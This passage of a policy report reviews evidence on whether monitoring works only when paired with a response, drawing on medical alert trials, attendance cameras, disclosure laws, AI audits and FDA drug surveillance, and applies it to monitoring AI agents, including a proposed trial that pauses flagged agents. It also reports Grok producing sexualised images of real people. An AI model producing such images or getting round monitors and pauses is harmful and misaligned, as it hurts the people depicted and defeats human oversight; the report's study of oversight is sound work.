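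A later analysis suggested that patients did better when doctors handled their alerts correctly. That comparison was not randomised, though, and doctors who respond promptly may give better care in other ways.

The CHAMPION trial came closer to keeping detection the same while changing the response. All 550 patients received an implant that measured pressure in the artery to the lungs, but doctors used the readings to guide treatment in only one group. That group had 39% fewer hospital admissions for heart failure. The implant's manufacturer funded the trial. The trial shows that acting on the readings was better than not acting on them, but it didn't test what happens when doctors receive the readings without a plan or staff for using them.

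### Alerts in hospitals

Hospital alerts usually go to doctors who have the authority to act, so if these alerts fail, the reason is more likely to be a lack of time, attention or effective treatment.

Hospitals can use blood tests to automatically detect acute kidney injury, in which the kidneys suddenly stop working properly. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021), a trial led by F. Perry Wilson of Yale, covered 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. For about half of them, software alerted their clinicians. Among patients with an alert, 21.3% got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without one.

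Results were worse at the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients. Physician's Weekly reports that 15.6% of patients with an alert died there, compared with 8.6% of those without. The researchers had planned in advance to examine each hospital separately, so they did not go looking for this result, but it comes from a small part of the trial and could be partly chance. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson wondered whether clinicians had given too much intravenous fluid or become distracted, but had no clear explanation. The finding is at least a reason not to assume that an ineffective alert is harmless.

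Adding instructions to alerts has not solved the problem. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* describes an earlier trial by Wilson's group, which paged a doctor and a pharmacist and sent them a link to treatment guidelines. Clinicians did not change how they managed the condition, and patients did no better. A smaller British trial in which someone phoned the clinical team with advice had similar results.

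Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, combined an electronic kidney alert with a care bundle, a set of recommended treatment steps. Among 2,208 patients, the combination increased diagnoses and interventions but did not improve kidney function or other outcomes. In a trial published in JAMA in 2024, adding experts' recommendations to kidney alerts also did not improve outcomes.

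In these trials, someone received the warning and often had a plan, so the weak point may be the treatment. For most cases of acute kidney injury, doctors have no drug that reliably reverses the damage. Wilson and Jungner's principle that screening needs an accepted treatment applies here too.

More specific alerts have shown some promise. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports on a randomised study of more than 5,000 patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. The alerts led clinicians to stop more of these drugs, and outcomes improved in one subgroup. That is weaker evidence than an improvement across all patients, but the alert did identify an action clinicians could take immediately. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients.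 It found no association between alerts and lower mortality, but did find less worsening of kidney injury, so kidney alerts may have some benefit.

An AI system that reads heart traces provides the clearest case of an alert that saved lives without a new response team. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of randomised trials and other studies, describes a trial of the system with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. The system read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For one group, it sent the doctor a report, plus a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The reduction was mainly among patients with high-risk traces, whose death rate was 31% lower than that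 of high-risk patients in the other group.

*Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* adds that 0.2% of the high-risk group died from heart causes with the alert, compared with 2.4% without it. It also notes that several of the researchers declared financial interests in the system.

This was paired monitoring, but the hospitals already had the capacity to respond. Their doctors could order tests, change treatment or move a patient to intensive care, and the alert identified patients who might need these steps. A kidney alert, by contrast, is based on a blood test that the doctor may have already seen. That difference could explain why one alert worked and the other did not, though no trial has compared them directly.

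In another trial from the same review, an AI system issued alerts for a type of heart attack in which an artery is blocked, which has an established treatment. With the alerts, the median time from arrival in the emergency department to the reopening of the artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. The review also includes a trial of an AI-assisted stethoscope and heart trace for women at risk of heart failure around childbirth. Screening found weak heart function in 4.1% of women, compared with 2.0% under standard care. This is a good detection result, but it doesn't show how many women avoided serious illness.

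### Attendance checks in Rajasthan

Attendance checks differ from medical alerts because the people being monitored often prefer not to be caught, whereas doctors may ignore an alert but rarely gain from the patient's illness. Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, took part in two experiments with attendance checks, one with nurses and one with teachers. It collected the attendance records in both, but controlled only the teachers' pay.

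Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, studied nurses in government health centres. Seva Mandir monitored attendance on Mondays at 33 randomly chosen single-nurse centres, while 39 others served as a comparison group. Nurses at the monitored centres had to stamp a register three times a day with a tamper-resistant machine. A nurse absent for more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for every recorded absence. If she was absent that often in a second month, the government would suspend her. Seva Mandir sent the records to the health administration, which paid the nurses and was responsible for the penalties.

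The researchers measured attendance separately through unannounced visits. From May to October 2006, they found nurses present on monitored days 59% of the time in the monitored centres and 30% in the others. From November 2006 to June 2007, attendance was 43% in both groups.

Seva Mandir was still collecting records, but supervisors had begun to accept more "exempt days", which counted as attendance because the nurse supposedly had official work elsewhere. The number of official meetings had not risen, and the extra exemptions were for activities such as surveys and immunisation, which were hard to check. Seva Mandir sent the district's chief medical officer graphs of the increase, but few nurses faced penalties in the later months. Nurses also reported more problems with the machines, and some machines looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall.

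The first six months show that monitoring with penalties can change behaviour. The later decline suggests that monitoring without penalties did not, which fits Becker's account of deterrence. This conclusion is less certain because the administration did not stop enforcing the rules at a randomly chosen time. Detection had also deteriorated, since a nurse with a broken machine was no longer observed. Attendance in the comparison centres rose as well, which explains part of why the gap narrowed.

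Even while the penalties made staff attendance more reliable, the centres did not treat more patients. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people may have given up on public health care, needed longer to notice the improvement, or not wanted the services on offer.

The experiment with teachers was more successful. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) studied small village schools that Seva Mandir ran itself. In 57 randomly chosen schools, a student photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day, using a camera that recorded the time. Teachers received 500 rupees a month for up to ten days of work and 50 rupees for each day after that. In 56 comparison schools, teachers received a flat 1,000 rupees a month and a reminder that they could lose their jobs for repeated absences.

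Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21% of the time in schools with cameras and 42% in the others. After a year, test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the schools with cameras (a standard deviation measures how widely students' scores vary). Four years after the programme began, teacher attendance was 72% in the schools with cameras and 61% in the others.

No group of teachers had cameras without the new pay scheme, so the main comparison can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues used a feature of the pay scheme to distinguish them. A teacher who has worked only five days, with five working days left in the month, can reach ten at most and will earn 500 rupees whether or not he turns up again that month. The camera still records his absences, but they don't reduce his pay. On the first day of the next month, the count restarts and attendance can again raise his pay.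 If the camera alone were enough to improve attendance, the change of month should make little difference to how often he turns up.

Attendance rose sharply at the start of the month among teachers who had been too far behind to earn a bonus, but not among those who had already passed ten days. Concern about being judged on monthly totals probably does not explain this pattern, because Seva Mandir looked at teachers' records over a year or more and fired nobody during the study.

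The researchers also built a statistical model of teachers' decisions and used it to estimate attendance with cameras but no bonus. A preferred version predicted 12.9 days of work a month, the same as the actual average in the comparison schools, which suggests that the cameras had little or no effect without the bonus. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how teachers differ, as the simplest version, which treated all teachers alike, predicted only 1.31 days.

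The two experiments took place in the same district and detected absence in similar ways. One likely reason for their different results is that Seva Mandir could base a teacher's pay directly on the attendance record, but had to rely on health officials to penalise a nurse. Those officials faced pressure from the nurses and little from patients. The teachers were also on short contracts and could earn more than before, while the nurses in these centres were permanent government employees who could only be penalised.

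### How far the results apply to AI

No published randomised trial appears to have kept the monitoring of AI agents the same while varying the response to alerts. *AIR* measured how long an automated response took, which is a different question. The case for attaching a response to an AI monitor therefore has to rely on evidence from other fields, including experiments with warnings to the owners of computer networks.

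Heart failure may take days to become an emergency, so a doctor who reads a warning the next morning can often still help, whereas an AI agent can delete files or send money in seconds. The heart trials are therefore more relevant to slower decisions, such as whether to suspend an account after a pattern of dangerous requests. None of the trials tested an automatic response to faster harms. OptiLink-HF still gives a reason to test every step from alarm to action, because transmission failures and failures by recipients both made a proper response less likely.

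It also matters whether anyone wants to defeat the monitor. Patients with kidney injury do not try to hide it, so the hospital trials are most like cases of accidents and ordinary software faults. Users who deliberately misuse an AI system are more like the nurses who broke their machines. The nurses' supervisors may be an even closer parallel to managers at an AI company, who could classify a worrying test result as an exception when acting on it would delay a product. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that giving someone the power to intervene may not help for long if they benefit from not using it.

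Another difference is that doctors could do little for many patients with kidney injury even after a correct warning, whereas a company can often stop a harmful AI system by switching it off. The kidney trials may therefore understate how much responding to a warning can help when a company controls the system. They are a better guide to open-weight models, which their developers cannot switch off.

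Trials are also poor at measuring rare disasters. Chaudhry and colleagues calculated that they needed 820 patients in each group to detect a 15% relative reduction in an outcome they expected in half of the patients. By the standard calculation, detecting the same relative reduction in an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 cases would take roughly 650,000 cases per group. A large AI company handles far more conversations than that, so it could run a trial of that size on common harms, but not on a catastrophe that might happen once.

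For common harms, the missing trial would be fairly simple to design. A company could run the same monitor on all its agents and randomly send alerts either to a routine review queue or to an engineer who can pause the agent immediately. In a third group, software could pause the agent automatically. Leaving serious alerts unanswered for an experiment would be wrong, so the company would have to limit the trial to minor harms or use simulated tasks. It should also count the useful work lost to unnecessary pauses.

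## Cases in which publication alone changed behaviour

Publishing a warning doesn't make anyone responsible for responding to it, but companies and doctors have sometimes changed their behaviour after someone published figures about them. Researchers can rarely randomise publication, so they mostly rely on natural experiments. When some places adopt a disclosure law and others don't, researchers compare how much each group changed and attribute any extra change in the adopting places to the law. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The best-known result in the field depends heavily on that assumption.

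### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Four weeks later, the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records from 1996 to 1998 with sales tax data and hospital admissions. They found that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned 5% more than they would have with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

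The hospital result mattered most, because inspectors might have become more generous once a low grade could drive away customers. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, which could reflect cleaner kitchens, softer marking or both. The fall in illness suggested that the kitchens were cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that the illness result came up in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

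Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, apparently because of contamination at a single egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region. Between 1997 and 1998, salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 20.0 to 16.1 in Los Angeles, and from 20.3 to 12.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades. When they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading policies, it produced roughly the same estimated effect.

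Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, reported that the decline in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but cases in Orange County had been falling since 1995, so the end of the outbreak is a better explanation. Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. There is therefore still evidence that the cards changed where people ate and how restaurants scored, but little evidence that they prevented illness.

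A later experiment with the review site Yelp supports the finding about customers. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the site reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert about the worst restaurants reduced these intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to receive a second one.

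### Pollution that companies report themselves

Better figures in the US Toxics Release Inventory may not mean less harm either. A 1986 law requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. The reporting requirement does not itself limit releases.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in a draft of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, summarise two studies of how investors reacted to pollution disclosures. Hamilton (1995) found that companies' share prices fell by 0.3%, or $4.1 million in stock value, on the day of the first disclosure. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies with the largest falls in share price went on to reduce their emissions the most. This is consistent with investors punishing polluters, though companies with surprisingly high emissions may also have had the easiest cuts to make.

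Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over the inventory's first decade. But other environmental laws became stricter in the same years, and companies often estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In 2006, de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations. Some of the reported reductions may therefore not have happened.

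### Notices of stolen data

By 2018, every American state required organisations to notify people whose personal data they had lost. These laws could reduce identity theft because people who receive a notice can freeze their credit or close accounts, and because companies may improve their security to avoid sending one.

Romanosky and colleagues (2011) compared states before and after they adopted data breach notification laws, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. In an earlier draft, with data up to 2007, they had estimated a 2% reduction, as Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

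Studies disagree about whether breach notification laws made data breaches less common. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no fall in misuse of the data over the longer term. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) found a significant fall in breaches. It also found that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and fix weaknesses in their systems. The laws also make companies disclose incidents they would once have kept quiet, which can hide a real fall in breaches.

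*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) comes closest to comparing paired and unpaired notices. For each legal provision, it compares states that have the provision with a weighted mix of states that don't, chosen to match the earlier trend in identity theft reports.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% |
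| Notice to a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| A fixed deadline for notice | −9.32% |
| A right for consumers to sue | −3.40% |
| Notice when thieves take encrypted data and can unlock it | −11.46% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.91% |

Telling a regulator appears to help more than telling only the victims. The comparison is imperfect because different states adopted each provision and each estimate has a different baseline. Setting a deadline was also about as effective as telling a regulator, perhaps because victims had more time to protect themselves. The increase in the last row is harder to explain. People may ignore notices when they receive too many, or the notices may prompt more people to report thefts, though Kesari finds little evidence for the second explanation.

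Customers seem to have played a smaller part than lawmakers expected. In 2014, the journalist Brian Krebs revealed that criminals had stolen card details from the retailer Home Depot, which later put the number at 56 million cards. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a rival Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's.

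Hydari and his co-authors found no such fall over the following weeks, so even a very large breach did not visibly drive customers to the competitor. Their sales estimate is imprecise, however, with a margin of error that allows a relative loss of roughly 16%. The estimate for customer visits is tighter and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The design would also miss a loss that was equally large at every store.

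### Surgeons' report cards

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Statisticians adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can often see risks that the data don't capture. Surgeons could therefore lower their published death rates by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

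*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. The study followed all elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but hospitals have little choice about who arrives with a heart attack.

After the report cards appeared, heart attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, from a base of 13.1%. All of the increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients became about two percentage points more likely to return to hospital with heart failure, from a base of 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but not significantly in another. One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to reach teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues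 still concluded that, at least in the short run, the cards did more harm than good.

When the same researchers looked only at patients who had surgery, the report cards seemed to have reduced deaths. A regulator who checked only the published figure would have thought the policy was working.

Other studies are more favourable to public reporting. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) pooled ten studies and found a 15% lower risk of death with public reporting, although the results varied widely. It also describes how deaths after bypass surgery in Ontario fell by 29% when hospitals received their results confidentially, and did not fall further when the results became public. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review, also found modest improvements, along with avoidance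 of high-risk patients.

The Ontario result suggests that some doctors improve simply because they learn how they are doing. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found a similar effect among surgeons in Pennsylvania, who responded four times as strongly to news about their own performance, apart from any effect on patient demand, as to profit incentives. In such cases the people who receive the information can also fix the problem, and publishing it may achieve little more than a private letter would.

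### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known AI example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The audit tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which made Face++. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and reported errors separately by gender and skin tone. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results before publication.

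Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding products from Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in 2019 as *Actionable Auditing*.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
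| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Six months after *Gender Shades* was published, Amazon's and Kairos's products still made errors that the companies named in the paper had greatly reduced. Amazon and Kairos could have read the paper too, which suggests that being named mattered more than knowing about the problem. But the comparison covers only five companies, and nobody had tested Amazon's or Kairos's software earlier, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The named companies may also have already been working on the problem, or may have tuned their products to the kind of photograph used in the tests.

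Police can also misuse face analysis that works well, so making a product more accurate does not necessarily make it less harmful. Amazon disputed the follow-up's methods when it appeared. The company suspended police use of its face recognition software in June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audit was at most one cause.

Recent public audits of AI have had less clear results. In February 2025, the BBC reported significant problems in 51% of the answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. A larger study with the European Broadcasting Union that October found them in 45%. The studies used different samples and didn't compare the named assistants with unnamed ones, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI developers on how much they disclose,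 and developers have apparently lost little by scoring badly. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, when some of the criteria were new.

Public exposure had a faster effect in January 2026, after journalists and researchers documented that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people. xAI restricted Grok's image generation within weeks, but by then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation, so the company was not responding to publicity alone.

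### Who supplied the response

Publication worked best when it named someone, used a measure that allowed comparison, and reached people who could punish the named party or go elsewhere. The named party also needed an affordable way to improve. A restaurant owner can clean a kitchen, for example, and a software company can retrain a model on more varied photographs. An entry in an AI incident database usually names a company, but it records a single event rather than a rate, so readers can't easily tell whether a competitor's product is safer.

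The surgeons' report cards met all these conditions and may still have harmed patients. Whether publication reduces harm also depends on whether reducing the harm is the easiest way to improve the published figure.

| Case | Who could respond | A way to improve the figure without reducing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Diners, owners, health inspectors | Persuade inspectors to mark generously |
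| Toxics Release Inventory | Investors, companies, other regulators | Change how the company estimates releases |
| Breach notices | Victims, companies, state attorneys general | Fail to notice or disclose a breach |
| Surgeons' report cards | Surgeons, hospitals, patients | Turn away the sickest patients |
| *Gender Shades* | The companies, their customers, the press | Tune the software to the test |

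All five cases were largely unpaired, since nobody had agreed in advance what to do about a particular figure. But in each case, some people already had the power to act, and publication gave them a reason to use it. Los Angeles restaurants were already subject to a health department that carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003. State attorneys general could penalise companies that failed to send breach notices, with maximum fines ranging from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida.

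Publication could also lead to new powers. There was no set response to the hidden-camera broadcast in Los Angeles, but the county created one within a month. The county supervisors could do this because they already had authority over restaurants and a working inspection service.

For AI, publication is most promising when the fault recurs, outsiders can measure it and the company controls the product. It is much less useful for open-weight models, because pressure on the developer can't change the copies people already have. Publication is also slow. The companies in *Gender Shades* had months to retrain their software, and errors kept affecting people in the meantime.

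## The record of drug safety surveillance

Drug regulators have collected reports of suspected side effects for decades, and they have a duty to examine those reports and legal powers to act on them. Drug safety therefore has one of the longest records of monitoring paired with the capacity to intervene, and some proposals for AI incident reporting copy its reporting systems. The record is good evidence of how often warnings lead to official action, but much weaker evidence of whether patients benefit.

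### From a report to a signal

*Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (Desai, Good et al., 2019) cites an estimate that companies test a new drug on between a few hundred and 3,000 people before approval. If a side effect occurs in one user in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Regulators therefore rely on doctors, patients and companies to report problems once the drug is on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps such reports in a public database, and the World Health Organization collates reports from 150 countries.

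One report can rarely establish that a drug caused an illness, because people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons. Analysts look for a signal, which is a pattern in reports that suggests a new danger and needs checking. A common method is disproportionality analysis, which compares how often an illness appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about other drugs. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, of which 30 mention liver failure, and 200,000 reports about other drugs, of which 1,000 mention it. Liver failure then appears in 3% of reports about the new drug and 0.5% of reports about other drugs, a sixfold difference.

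That does not mean the drug makes liver failure six times as likely. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) explains that the databases don't record how many people took each drug, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Patients taking the new drug may already have had liver disease, or a newspaper story may have prompted them to report problems. Free online calculators also produce these ratios in seconds, so a researcher can test hundreds of combinations of drugs and reactions and publish the few that stand out by chance.

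### From a signal to an action

The FDA's *Collaborative Identification, Evaluation, and Resolution of a Newly Identified Safety Signal (NISS)* (2020) describes how staff should handle a new safety signal. An employee who notices a serious signal opens a record and normally has 45 days to decide, with colleagues, whether it needs a full evaluation. If it does, the FDA notifies the manufacturer and forms a team. The evaluation should take no more than six months if the danger could affect public health or the drug's balance of benefits and risks, and no more than twelve months otherwise. Managers can allow up to six more months if, for example, the company has not yet answered a question. In an emergency, senior leaders set the timetable.

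One official then decides whether the evidence supports the risk, refutes it or is inconclusive, and what the FDA should do. Every signal that reaches this stage has a named decision maker and a deadline, which are basic parts of a response channel. But the procedure sets no deadline for carrying out the action.

| Action | What changes | What protection still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Public communication | Doctors and patients learn about the danger | Whether they read it and change what they do |
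| Label change, up to a prominent boxed warning | The official information about the drug | Whether doctors follow the new advice |
| Required study | The company gathers more evidence | How long patients remain exposed in the meantime |
| Risk management programme | Conditions on use, such as patient consent | Whether clinics apply the conditions |
| Withdrawal from the market | Doctors can no longer prescribe the drug | Whether patients have a suitable alternative |

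European regulators have similar options. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* lists urgent safety restrictions and further studies among them. Most of these actions are warnings. When the FDA changes a label in response to a safety signal, patients are no safer until doctors act on the change.

The FDA seems to keep to its timetable in most cases. *Assessment of Systems and Processes to Support Evaluation of Postmarket Safety Signals* (2022), which the agency commissioned from Eastern Research Group, found that most signals opened between May 2020 and April 2021 met the 45-day limit and that most evaluations finished on time. But some staff delayed opening a record to get more time for preliminary work, which made the process look faster than it was.

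### How many signals led to action

A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of potential safety signals from its database. The FDA (2011) explains in its procedure for these lists, last revised in December 2025, that a listed drug does not necessarily cause the suspected problem. The FDA usually publishes the list while staff are still investigating.

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) followed up the 603 potential signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021, the FDA had resolved 413 of them, taking regulatory action on 322 (78%). The action included a label change in 319 cases and a public communication in 59.

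Some decisions took years. Of the 399 signals that were at least three years old, 27 were still open. The FDA's list for April to June 2022 includes a drug interaction involving everolimus and sirolimus, which suppress the immune system, and in October 2025 the agency was still evaluating whether it needed to act. The FDA's speed varied widely, even within its list from the end of 2023. In March 2026, staff were still considering a possible link between acetaminophen (paracetamol) and a build-up of acid in the blood. Redesigning a label is easier than establishing what caused an illness, and the labels of some adenosine injections, which looked confusingly like those of another heart drug, had changed by July 2024.

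The 78% figure applies only to signals that the FDA considered serious enough to list. Under the current procedure, the agency lists a signal only after deciding to evaluate it, and Eastern Research Group found that staff had closed most signals before that stage. The share of all signals that lead to action is therefore probably much lower. That need not be a fault, since the early checks are partly meant to remove false positives.

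The FDA often acted with little support from published research. Dhodapkar and colleagues examined 82 signals from 2014 and 2015 more closely, of which the FDA had resolved 76. They found relevant published research on 57 of these, but for only 17 did at least one study support the FDA's decision. The FDA's Sentinel programme, which analyses health records, had published relevant assessments of four signals, and none supported the agency's action.

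HCPLive quotes the researchers as saying that the FDA has "a low evidentiary threshold" for adding side effects to labels. The agency may instead have relied on company data or other evidence that outsiders could not see. A lack of supporting evidence also doesn't rule out a side effect, because rare ones can be very hard to confirm. In an editorial also quoted by HCPLive, Barbara Mintzes and Colleen Fuller asked regulators to publish the evidence behind all their decisions, including decisions not to act. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the FDA is being cautious or careless.

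Signals published in medical journals have no such decision maker. Loke and colleagues identified 56 suspected new side effects, involving 24 drugs, in disproportionality studies from 2017 to 2021. When they searched in June 2023, they found no study confirming any of them. One later study had examined birth outcomes after the use of certain antivirals and found no association. Other researchers had cited the original papers a median of seven times, but hardly anyone had tested the signals.

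An earlier study by the same group had a similar result for 63 published case reports. Almost six years after publication, 52 of the suspected reactions had received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported only three.

The FDA's 78% and the journals' zero measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the response channel made the difference. Loke and colleagues looked for confirming research, not label changes. The FDA also filters its signals before publishing them, while the journal signals may include many false alarms. The safer conclusion is that publishing a signal does not ensure that anyone checks it, even when the readers are experts.

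### Rofecoxib and the power to change a label

Merck sold the arthritis drug rofecoxib as Vioxx. In March 2000, it completed the VIGOR trial, which compared a high dose of rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller. Patients taking rofecoxib had five times the risk of a heart attack as those taking naproxen. Merck gave the results to the FDA in June, and a medical journal published them that November.

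Merck argued that rofecoxib was safe and that naproxen had protected the hearts of the patients who took it. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not settle this. But naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks to explain the whole difference. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, told a Senate committee that a 2002 study found twice the normal risk of heart attack with high-dose rofecoxib, and that another study found naproxen had no effect on the risk. Graham worked on drug safety at the FDA and strongly criticized its handling of the case.

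FDA officials and Merck negotiated over a new label from February 2001 until they agreed in April 2002. KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels* reports that each side rejected many of the other's proposals. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told senators that the agency lacked the authority to dictate a label. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says* quotes her as saying that this power "would be very helpful".

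The resulting warning was weak. *Vioxx's History and the Need for Better Procedures and Better Testing* (Gilhooley, 2007) reports that the label urged caution in patients with heart disease but called the significance of the findings "unknown". Graham complained that the heart attack risk did not appear in the label's "Warnings" section, and testified that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Merck voluntarily withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial confirmed the risk and more than four years after the FDA received the VIGOR results.

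The FDA had no power to order Merck to change the label's wording. It could have tried to remove the high-dose version from the market, as Graham thought it should, but it did not. Its powers were poorly suited to an uncertain danger, because it could only negotiate with the company or take a drastic step that would be hard to defend if Merck turned out to be right. If Graham was correct about prescribing, an earlier label change of the same kind would have done little for patients.

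The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 filled part of this gap. It set time limits for negotiations over labels and let the FDA order a label change if the negotiations failed. It also let the agency require studies of drugs already on sale.

Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, tested whether the FDA acted faster after the FDA Amendments Act. They followed 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 until the end of 2024, and measured the time from each approval to the first major safety action, which could be a withdrawal, a new or stronger boxed warning, or a safety communication. The FDA took such action on 130 of the drugs. About eight of the 560 (1.4%) were withdrawn, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

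Doernberg and colleagues found no statistically significant change overall in the time to FDA action. Their main estimate was a 60% shorter time, but the confidence interval ran from 85% shorter to 7% longer, so a large improvement remains possible. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it leaves out every drug on which the FDA took no early action. The share of drugs with an early action was also lower after the law, at 14.4% compared with 20.7%, though this difference could be due to chance.

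The study is also an imperfect test of whether the new powers worked. It measured time from approval, which includes how long the danger took to appear and how long people took to notice it. A faster response to the same signal would shorten only the time after that. The study did not count ordinary label changes as actions, although they are by far the most common response to signals and the law made them easier to obtain. The drugs themselves may also have changed. Those that the FDA had approved through its fast-track and breakthrough programmes tended to have earlier safety actions, perhaps because it had approved them on less evidence. According to AJMC, the researchers suggest that the power to order label changes could explain the earlier actions, but caution that their study cannot establish the cause.

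### Whether doctors follow warnings

A doctor who reads a warning about a drug has the authority to stop prescribing it, but might not. The heartburn drug cisapride could disturb the heart's rhythm in patients who had certain conditions or took certain other medicines. In 1998, the FDA strengthened the drug's boxed warning and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. Smalley and colleagues (2000) compared prescribing at three sites in the year before and the year after. The share of users who should not have been taking cisapride fell by two percentage points at each site, from 26% to 24%, from 30% to 28% and from 60% to 58%.

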